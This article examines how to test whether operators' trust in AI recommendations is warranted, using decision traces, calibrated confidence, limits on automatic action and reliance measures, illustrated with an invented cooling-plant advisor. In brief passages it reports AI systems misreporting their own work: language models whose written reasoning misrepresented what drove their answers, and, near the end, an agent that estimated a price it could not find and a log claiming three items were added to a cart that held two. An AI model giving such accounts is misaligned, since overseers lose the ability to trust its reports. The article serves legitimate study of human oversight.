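# Testing whether operators' trust in AI recommendations is warranted: understandable traces, calibrated confidence and limits on automatic action

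## What operators are asked to judge

AI decision-support systems give recommendations to people who run plants, networks, aircraft and software. A recommendation is a proposed action that a person may accept, change or reject. Many systems attach a decision trace and a confidence figure. The decision trace is a record that shows people the evidence, reasoning steps and actions behind the recommendation, and the confidence figure is the system's stated probability of being right. Some systems may also carry out part of what they recommend. Bounded actuation means letting a system act alone only within enforced limits, with anything beyond them blocked or sent to a person.

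People had to judge automated systems long before machine learning was used in control rooms, and they sometimes trusted them too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Most of the vocabulary for these failures comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

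In an invented example, an AI advisor monitors a plant that sends chilled water to rooms full of computers. The setpoint is the temperature at which water should leave the plant, normally 7 °C. Raising it saves electricity, but raising it too far lets the rooms overheat. The advisor proposes setpoint changes, each with a trace and a confidence figure. The trace shows the load forecast, the weather, the sensor readings and the alternatives the advisor compared. The confidence figure is its stated probability that the change will save energy and keep the rooms within their temperature limit. The advisor may change the setpoint itself by up to 1 °C an hour, between 6 and 8 °C. Changes beyond these limits need approval. On a mild afternoon, it might raise the setpoint from 7 to 7.5 °C on its own, then recommend 9 °C for the night with 85% confidence and wait for approval.

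### Operator, engineer and supervisor

The operator is the person who decides, when the 9 °C recommendation appears, whether to accept it. They have perhaps two minutes, sometimes a few seconds, and other alarms to attend to. The screen shows the recommendation, the 85%, as much of the trace as fits, and the plant's own gauges. A full account of how the model works would not help in that time, but a pointer to the one sensor worth checking might.

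An engineer, who diagnoses and adjusts the system, may review the same recommendation a day later using the sensor history, the logs and earlier versions of the model. The engineer needs to find the cause, which might be a stale weather feed, a drifting thermometer, or a forecast built only on winter data. A trace that reads smoothly but leaves out a failed data query will mislead the engineer.

The supervisor answers for both of them and reviews decisions after the event. By then the supervisor knows the outcome, which the operator did not. That knowledge helps, but it also makes an accepted recommendation that went badly look careless, even if everything on the screen supported it. The supervisor has to judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the operator could see and, over some months of decisions, whether the limits are still right. For that purpose, a trace is stronger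 evidence of procedure than of reasoning. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, describe an audit trail that makes each step of AI-assisted text analysis traceable. They concede that it cannot guarantee a justification written by the model reflects what drove its output, and cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which language models' written reasoning systematically misrepresented the factors behind their answers.

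Lee and See divide the information on which trust can be based into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). Operators mostly have information about performance, engineers need to understand the process, and supervisors must also ask about purpose, for instance whether people have begun to use an energy-saving advisor to decide when a worn chiller is safe to run. This match between roles and kinds of information is only approximate, because people infer one kind from another. An operator who has seen a run of good setpoints will tend to assume that the method behind them is sound. Lee and See add that trust based on a single kind of information can be fragile.

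A supplier's test in which engineers had an afternoon to study each trace is poor evidence of how well operators will judge a trace in two minutes.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed if things go wrong. Other researchers had instead defined trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable, or as a state of risk that results from acting. Lee and See borrow an ordering from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

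Circumstances often prevent operators from acting on their trust or distrust of an AI advisor. An operator may trust the advisor but ignore its recommendation because a pump has just tripped. Another may distrust it but press "accept" because there isn't time for a ten-minute check. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance independently of trust. We therefore cannot infer reliance from a high score on a trust questionnaire, or trust from a high acceptance rate, and neither figure shows whether operators should trust or rely on the system.

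That last matter is one of calibration, a word with two uses in this field. A system's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% turn out correct. Anyone with the logs and the outcomes can check this without interviewing operators. A person's trust is calibrated, in Lee and See's sense, when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. The advisor's percentages might be exact while the operators never look at them, or the operators might have learned from long experience how far to trust an advisor whose percentages are meaningless. Calling the human kind "warranted trust" avoids confusion and leaves "calibrated" for the confidence figure.

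An operator's trust should match the advisor's reliability in each situation, not only on average. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time in mild weather and 60% of the time in heatwaves, and one recommendation in seven falls in a heatwave. Its overall record is 90%. An operator who trusts it at 90% every day trusts it slightly too little in mild weather and far too much in heatwaves, when the rooms have least margin. Lee and See have three terms for what this operator's trust lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions, so that an operator might trust the advisor's load forecasts but doubt its handling of faulty sensors.

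In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) describe trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers therefore usually test for warranted trust by making the system more or less trustworthy and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it. Benk and Sokol think the field has stretched this idea too far, because it presupposes a known right answer and a fixed set of options. Their example is a hiker who takes an AI's correct advice about the shorter path, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, and slips and is hurt. Whether the hiker's trust in the advice was warranted has little to do with whether walking on was wise. The objection is weaker for setpoint recommendations, because operators can usually tell from the logs whether a change saved energy and kept the rooms cool, at least if somebody made the change. It would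 be much stronger if the advisor began to recommend which rooms to sacrifice in a power shortage.

People may not distinguish between these notions either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 UK adults rated an AI's verdicts on 15 images of skin lesions. They barely distinguished their trust in a verdict from its trustworthiness or from their estimate of its accuracy, and their ratings did not steadily approach the system's actual performance over the 15 cases. An operator with ten years' experience at a plant may do better, but the study tested only lay people in one short session.

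### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two directions of error misuse and disuse, terms the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions; the word implies no bad intent. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of it to false alarms, which result from designers ignoring how rare the fault is. Suppose a chiller fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of healthy checks. Over 1,000 checks it will sound about once for a real fault and ten times falsely. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually miss a real fault. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect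 on people, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not automated. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

For a single recommendation, the corresponding terms are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong recommendation that a worthwhile check would have caught, and underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one. A check may not be worthwhile if it takes ten minutes to catch a half-degree mistake that costs a few pence of electricity.

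Much overreliance stems from competing tasks and from the automation's own reliability. According to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Lehle and Kaesmayr, drawing on that review and on older work, point out that people monitor a system less actively as it gets better and may be less able to deal with its failures. They conclude that designers should set the points in a procedure where a human must decide, and should not rely on vigilance alone. They offer no data on whether this works. The question has some legal weight because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee while in use, and leaves the means largely to the companies that build and run them.

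The other mechanism is automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in 1998 with pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits, and used the term to mean relying on automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 policy paper, applies the term more widely to any tendency to rely too much on AI. The narrower meaning is more useful for designing a test, because testers can observe whether an operator looked for other information.

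Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's directive without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students using a simplified flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always right.

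Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events on average, against 0.18 for those who had never had an aid. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about two in three, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. Students at a simulator are not process operators, and the experiment could not measure how often people would have made the same wrong moves without a directive. Participants estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, but it was 94%. They underrated the aid and over-relied on it in the same session, which is a good reason not to measure reliance by questionnaire.

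In the cooling plant, accepting the 9 °C recommendation while a gauge shows one room already warming would be a commission error. Omission errors are more likely inside the band. When the advisor moves the setpoint by half a degree on its own, the operator has no recommendation to accept or reject, and nobody will notice a mistake unless they happen to be looking.

### How much of the work is automated

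The word "automated" is too imprecise for such a system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The advisor has two places on this scheme, depending on the size of the change.

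| Function | Changes within the limits | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Advisor collects sensor and weather data | The same |
| Analysing it | Advisor forecasts load and compares setpoints | The same |
| Selecting a decision | Advisor decides | Advisor proposes, operator decides |
| Carrying out the action | Advisor moves the setpoint | Advisor moves the setpoint after approval |

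Bounded actuation fully automates the last two functions within a small range and hands the decision back to a person outside it. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge such a design first by its consequences for human performance, then by criteria that include the automation's reliability and the harm its decisions and actions could cause. The limits reduce that harm, since an unsupervised mistake of 1 °C does less damage than one of 3 °C, but they don't make the advisor wrong less often.

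Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require them to coordinate in new ways. In the plant, the operator now shares control of the setpoint with the advisor. A recommendation to go from 8 to 9 °C looks modest to an operator who doesn't know that the advisor already raised the setpoint from 7 to 8 °C in the past hour.

### The claim to be tested

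A supplier might claim that operators understand the advisor's reasoning, can rely on its confidence, and trust it more because there are limits on what it can do on its own. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other two are true.

One requirement is that people understand the trace. An operator with two minutes to read it should be able to tell what the recommendation is based on and notice when that evidence is bad. An engineer should be able to use it to find the cause of a problem. People can find a trace clear, or like it, without being able to do these things.

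The confidence figure should also be accurate, and operators should use it. Recommendations marked 85% should be correct about 85% of the time, and operators should check one marked 60% more carefully than one marked 95%.

The remaining claim is that the limits raise trust without raising overreliance. A cap of 1 °C an hour gives operators a sound reason to worry less about what the advisor does by itself, but not to check the 9 °C recommendation less carefully, since that recommendation lies outside the cap and is as likely to be wrong as before. The claim is false if operators who work under the limits accept more large recommendations that are wrong than operators who work without them, regardless of how much they say they trust the system.

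## Choosing measures of trust and reliance

A tester who wants to find out whether operators accept more wrong recommendations when limits are in place has to decide what to count, and the choice can change the answer. There is no standard set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, the usual name for following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of overreliance, eight a rate of underreliance, and eight how often people agreed with the AI. Twenty also collected participants' ratings, such as how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt.

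### One hundred recommendations

These measures are easiest to compare on a single set of decisions. Suppose a tester takes 100 of the advisor's setpoint recommendations from the cooling plant's records, of which 80 were right and 20 were wrong. An operator first sees each proposed change beside the plant's gauges, without the advisor's verdict, and decides whether to make it. The screen then shows the recommendation, the trace and the confidence figure, and the operator approves or rejects the change. The tester also mixes in some changes that the advisor advised against, so that the operator can't assume it supports every change, but leaves these out of the count.

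Alone, the operator would have approved 60 of the 80 good changes and refused 14 of the 20 bad ones, for 74 correct decisions. With advice, the operator approves 15 of the 20 good changes they had first refused. Of the 14 bad changes they had first refused, they still refuse nine but approve the other five. The remaining 66 decisions, on which operator and advisor agreed from the start, do not change, and six of them are shared mistakes. This gives 60 + 15 + 9, or 84 correct decisions. The operator accepts 75 of the 80 right recommendations and 11 of the 20 wrong ones.

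### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, here 86 of 100. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's recommendation. The operator initially disagreed with the AI on 34 changes and switched on 20 of them, correctly in 15 cases and wrongly in five, so the switch fraction is 59%. Neither figure depends on whether the AI was right. An operator who accepted every recommendation without looking would score 100% on both. Agreement also includes the 66 decisions the operator would have made without advice. For that reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's illusions about their own competence affect reliance, limits its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement.

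Setpoints are numbers, so a tester could also use the weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. An operator who would have chosen 8 °C, sees a recommendation of 9 °C and settles on 8.5 °C has a weight of 0.5. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction inverted, which would give 2. Unlike a yes-or-no measure, the weight of advice captures partial acceptance, but like that measure, it does not account for whether 9 °C was right.

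Final accuracy reflects whether decisions are right, but it doesn't separate better judgement from greater acceptance of advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) point out that an intervention can raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more advice. An operator who approved all 100 changes without looking at them would score 80%, six points more than the 74% the operator scores alone. But an operator who approves 86 changes and scores 84% is telling some good changes from bad ones, because approving 86 at random would score about 72% on average.

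Accuracy also means little without a baseline, and a person working alone is an easier baseline to beat than the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and compared people who had AI help with the better of the two working alone. On average the combination did worse, with a Hedges' g (the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation) of -0.23 (95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). It beat that baseline where people were better than the AI and fell short where the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports these effects from the same analysis as +0.46 and -0.54, and the gain over people working alone as 0.64.

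A successor to that analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found much the same pattern in more studies. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes, but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35 across the 171 from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons could therefore show whether the person added anything to the AI. Results varied so widely between experiments that neither average reliably predicts the result at one plant. Still, the example's 84% would be an unusual success, because the advisor (80%) is better than the operator (74%), and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the AI was the better of the two. A supplier who reports a rise from 74% to 84% should also report the advisor's 80%.

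### Eight combinations of decision and advice

A person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies they reviewed into three views of how to label these combinations. Under the traditional view, used in ten studies, only the advice and the final decision matter. The appropriateness view, used in another ten, comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) and covers only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. The dominance view, used in two studies and proposed by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, concerns how the technology influences the person, for better or worse.

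| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Excluded | Detrimental reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial underreliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 5 |
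| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Excluded | Detrimental underreliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

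The same word can mean different things in different columns. An operator who abandons a wrong first decision for correct advice shows appropriate reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial overreliance" in the dominance view, where "overreliance" means only that the person gave way to the machine. The dominance view also adds a balance of influence. In the example, advice corrected 15 wrong decisions and spoiled five correct ones.

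Rates of overreliance also differ, because researchers count different decisions and divide by different totals. The traditional rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepted, which is 11 of 20, or 55%. Raees and Papangelis, in their list of formulas, count the cases where the operator was right at first but switched to a wrong decision after advice. They divide these by all initial disagreements, which gives 5 of 34, or 15%. If we divide the same five cases by the 14 in which a right first decision met wrong advice, the rate is 36%. A supplier could truthfully report any of these figures as the operator's overreliance. The rate of underreliance also depends on the total used. The operator rejected five of the 80 right recommendations, or 6%, but those five are 15% of the initial disagreements.

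### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues object to the traditional rates because they do not show why someone ended up right or wrong. A person who accepts correct advice may have recognised it as correct, or may already have held the same opinion. They also see an ethical difference between an operator who gave up a correct decision because of the AI's advice and one who would have been wrong anyway. They therefore record a first decision and exclude the four combinations in which it matches the advice. If the person keeps a matching decision, it is impossible to tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they change it, Schemmer and colleagues regard that as collaboration, not reliance.

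They summarise the four remaining combinations in two ratios. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the share of wrong first decisions that the person corrected after correct advice:

RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.75

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of right first decisions that survived wrong advice:

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) = 9 ÷ (9 + 5) = 0.64

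A tester needs both ratios, because an operator who always gives way has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never gives way has the reverse. Explanations have also affected the two ratios differently. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment with 200 participants, as summarised in *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed influential features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise (the fall in RSR could be anything from 1.0% to 24.6%), but the examples would have looked like an improvement if only RAIR had been reported.

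The two ratios leave out the six shared mistakes, which make up more than half of the wrong recommendations that the operator accepted. A supervisor can't ignore those, since the rooms overheat even if the operator had made the same mistake before seeing the recommendation. The ratios also make it hard to compare operators, because each person's own first decisions determine which cases are counted. An expert who at first misjudges only five good changes has probably misjudged harder cases than a novice who misjudges 20, so a lower RAIR need not mean worse use of advice.

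Collecting a first decision also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions do not include this step and that people may anchor on their first answer. The step also makes operators think before seeing the advice, so a trial may find less overreliance than occurs in ordinary work. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review at least partly used a procedure with a first decision or several stages.

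### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Two measures from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise, separate an operator's ability to recognise good recommendations from a general tendency to accept them. In this theory, each recommendation gives the operator some evidence that it is right. The evidence is stronger on average for right recommendations than for wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. The operator accepts a recommendation when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The ability is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two distributions in standard deviations. The tendency is measured by the criterion, c, which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

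Both come from two proportions. H is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepted, 75 ÷ 80 = 0.9375. F is the share of wrong ones accepted, 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55. The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, so z(0.9375) = 1.534 and z(0.55) = 0.126. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.534 − 0.126 = 1.41

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (1.534 + 0.126) = −0.83

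A d′ of zero would mean that the operator accepted wrong recommendations as often as right ones. At 1.41, the operator has a moderate ability to tell them apart. With the same ability and a neutral threshold (c = 0), the operator would accept 76% of the right recommendations and reject 76% of the wrong ones. The actual threshold is well below neutral, so the operator accepts nearly all the right recommendations and over half of the wrong ones.

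The same calculation for the operator's first decisions, with H at 60 ÷ 80 and F at 6 ÷ 20, gives a d′ of 1.20 and a criterion of -0.08. Advice therefore improved discrimination only a little, and with only 20 wrong recommendations, even that gain could be due to chance. The operator's readiness to accept recommendations increased a great deal. If d′ had stayed at 1.20 and only the criterion had changed, accuracy would have reached about 82%, so most of the rise from 74% to 84% came from accepting recommendations more often when most of them were right.

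Whether this lean towards acceptance is a fault depends on how often the AI is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is. When 80% of recommendations are right and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the criterion that gives the most correct decisions is ln(20 ÷ 80) ÷ 1.41, or -0.98, slightly further towards acceptance than the operator's. With the same 80% accuracy, if accepting a bad change is four times as harmful as refusing a good one, the best criterion is zero and the operator is far too lenient. A low d′ isn't always the operator's fault either. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to spot, from random ones, which leave no clue. If all the errors are random, the best strategy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often.

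In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people received one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when they received separate advice from each type of data. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as an improvement in telling right advice from wrong, and the same caution applies to traces.

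Some researchers who use d′ treat the AI's error as the signal to detect, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the criterion. If an operator accepts every right recommendation or rejects every wrong one, z is infinite, so testers usually add half a case to each count. The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong recommendations has the same spread. Unlike RAIR and RSR, d′ doesn't require a first decision, but testers must know whether the rejected recommendations were right. In live operation nobody learns whether a change that the operator refused would have worked, so d′ is mainly useful in trials.

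### How much better the operator could have done

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that they relied on the AI too little. Yet when researchers examine the same experiments case by case, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and they report overreliance. Guo and colleagues say that the definition does not separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

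They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. For the operator this is 20 of 34, or 59%, the same as the switch fraction in a yes-or-no task. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how it relates to outcomes. The baseline is the score from always following the better of person and AI, which is 80 here. The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score when choosing between the two case by case. An intermediate score is the best that the rational decision-maker could reach if held to the person's actual reliance level. From these come two losses:

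reliance loss = (benchmark − intermediate score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (intermediate score − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the cooling plant example, suppose the only visible difference among the 34 disagreements is whether the sensor readings in the trace match the plant's gauges. They match in 20 cases, and the advisor is right in 17 of those. In the other 14, the advisor is right in only three. The rational policy is to follow the advisor when the readings match and otherwise keep the first decision. This gives 17 + 11 = 28 correct decisions. Adding the 60 cases in which the operator and the advisor were both right from the start gives a benchmark of 88. The policy follows the advisor in 20 of the 34 cases, as often as the operator did, so the intermediate score is also 88 and the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (88 − 84) ÷ (88 −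 80), or one half.

This operator accepted 55% of the wrong recommendations by the traditional count, so a manager might urge more scepticism. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, the operator relies on the advisor the right amount but in the wrong cases, and would gain more from a display that flags the mismatched readings. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way and, in the one by Bansal and colleagues, attributed only a small proportion of the lost performance to over- or underreliance.

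To use this method, the tester must know what each outcome is worth and how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case. With only 34 disagreements, the tester could easily mistake a chance pattern for a real one and set the benchmark too high. Benk and Sokol also apply their objection about fixed options to this framework, but the objection has little force for routine setpoint changes.

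### What trust questionnaires can show

None of these figures measures trust, so a supplier who claims that limits on automatic action raise trust has to ask people about their trust. Their answers may predict poorly what they then do.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. They could do so on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance slipped. Before the trials, they completed a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they rated their trust in the automation they had just used on a 12-item checklist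 from Jian and colleagues (2000).

Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, how often they chose to use it or how often they followed the prompts. The kind of task and the workload mattered more. Aviators handed over tracking and resource management more often than communications or system monitoring, and they were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. They used automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable, so their use did not follow reliability either, at least over that range. Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect. The study also measured how much the aviators used the automation, but not whether each use was wise.

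A newer experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found that people who scored higher on scales of trust in the system did follow its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The two results are compatible, since a simple correlation of that size among 17 people would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed advice, and that measure doesn't show whether they followed it when it was right. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to score lower on trust. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A plant manager who wanted recommendations checked would have little reason to try to raise that participant's trust score.

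Common trust scales have other weaknesses. Researchers can combine the trust and distrust items of the Jian checklist into a single score or report them separately, so two studies using it may not report the same quantity. Scores reflect the person as well as the machine. Aviators who were generally more inclined to trust automation gave higher ratings after the trials, and individuals still differed widely after the analysis allowed for that tendency. A tester should therefore compare operators' scores with their own earlier scores, or average over randomly formed groups. A rating at the end of a session covers everything the system did, so it cannot show whether an operator trusts half-degree adjustments but doubts a jump to 9 °C. Respondents may also not distinguish between the ideas that researchers want to measure, as Ventura and colleagues found with lay people judging skin lesions.

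### The people behind the published results

Researchers have used these measures almost entirely with people unlike plant operators. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and seven simulated the AI. The tasks ranged from classifying birds to approving loans, and they usually had a fixed right answer and took a single session. These studies provide little evidence of how reliance develops over months with the same system.

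Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five in which the effect was negative and six in which there was none. The helpful methods included second opinions and cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they accept advice. Highlighting influential features, showing similar examples and displaying the AI's uncertainty made no difference overall. Difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system made reliance worse. The studies may disagree partly because they emphasise different measures, so an intervention that raises RAIR but lowers RSR can count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

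### A minimum set of measures

For the cooling plant, a tester could manage with the following measures, reported as counts as well as percentages.

| Measure | In the example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the operator alone, the AI alone and the two together | 74%, 80%, 84% | Without the AI's own score, nobody can tell whether the operator's review improves on the recommendations or spoils them. |
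| Wrong recommendations accepted and right ones rejected | 11 of 20 and 5 of 80 | These are the mistakes that reach the plant or cost it savings, including mistakes that operator and AI share. |
| d′ and criterion | 1.41 and -0.83 | Together they separate better judgement from a greater readiness to accept, which accuracy and acceptance rates mix. |
| RAIR and RSR, where the trial collects a first decision | 0.75 and 0.64 | They show how often advice repairs the operator's mistakes and how often sound decisions survive bad advice. |
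| One trust questionnaire, with the same items and scoring each time | A score before and after the limits come in | The supplier's claim is partly about attitude. If scores rise while the criterion falls and d′ does not improve, operators feel safer and accept more mistakes. |

All the behavioural measures apply to recommendations that need approval. For changes that the advisor makes without approval, a tester has to plant some wrong ones and count how many the operator notices.

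## Testing whether people understand a decision trace and can use it

A count of accepted mistakes measures how good an operator's decisions were, but not whether the trace affected them. An operator who refuses the 9 °C recommendation may have spotted a stale weather reading in the trace, or may have checked a gauge without opening the trace. To find out, a tester gives people traces with known faults, sets them tasks that require understanding the trace, and compares their decisions with those of people who had no trace.

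### Why "I understood it" is not evidence

Asking readers whether a trace was clear is easier than testing whether they understood it, but their answers can mislead. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Those who saw the model's own reasoning trace said yes 56.5% of the time. Another group saw a short argument for the answer, written afterwards by a different model. This argument could not show how the first model had reached its answer, yet the group said yes 83% of the time.

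When readers found a trace helpful, they judged the answer to be right 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. But their judgements were correct 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues don't attribute the higher accuracy to the unhelpful traces themselves, since most of the answers behind them were wrong. Still, readers' sense that they had understood a trace did not show that they could judge its answer.

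User ratings are sometimes the main evidence for a new trace design. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divides traces into self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and partial result, so that a reader can check one step without remembering the whole solution. The design did as well as ordinary traces on mathematical problems, and users found it more useful and easier to use. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that marks likely errors in a long trace and draws how they spread to later steps. Sixteen users gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study had no comparison group. Both designs may well help, but we need a test with right and wrong answers to find out.

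### Choosing traces and seeding errors

The tester should start with real traces from the plant's records, including untidy ones with retries and missing data. Suppose they choose 24 traces from different seasons and with setpoint changes of different sizes. They make a copy of each with one seeded error, a mistake placed there on purpose. One engineer inserts the error, and another checks the copy against the raw logs to confirm where the error is and that there are no others. Each reader sees eight altered traces and 16 clean ones. The tester varies which traces are altered, so that each is altered for a third of the readers and an unusually hard trace doesn't count against only one version.

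Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used a similar method to compare six trace formats. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that the model answered correctly in every format. They then put one error into each altered trace and checked it by hand. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

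Real mistakes can be harder to notice when they involve something missing. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the log's record that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the cart contained only two.

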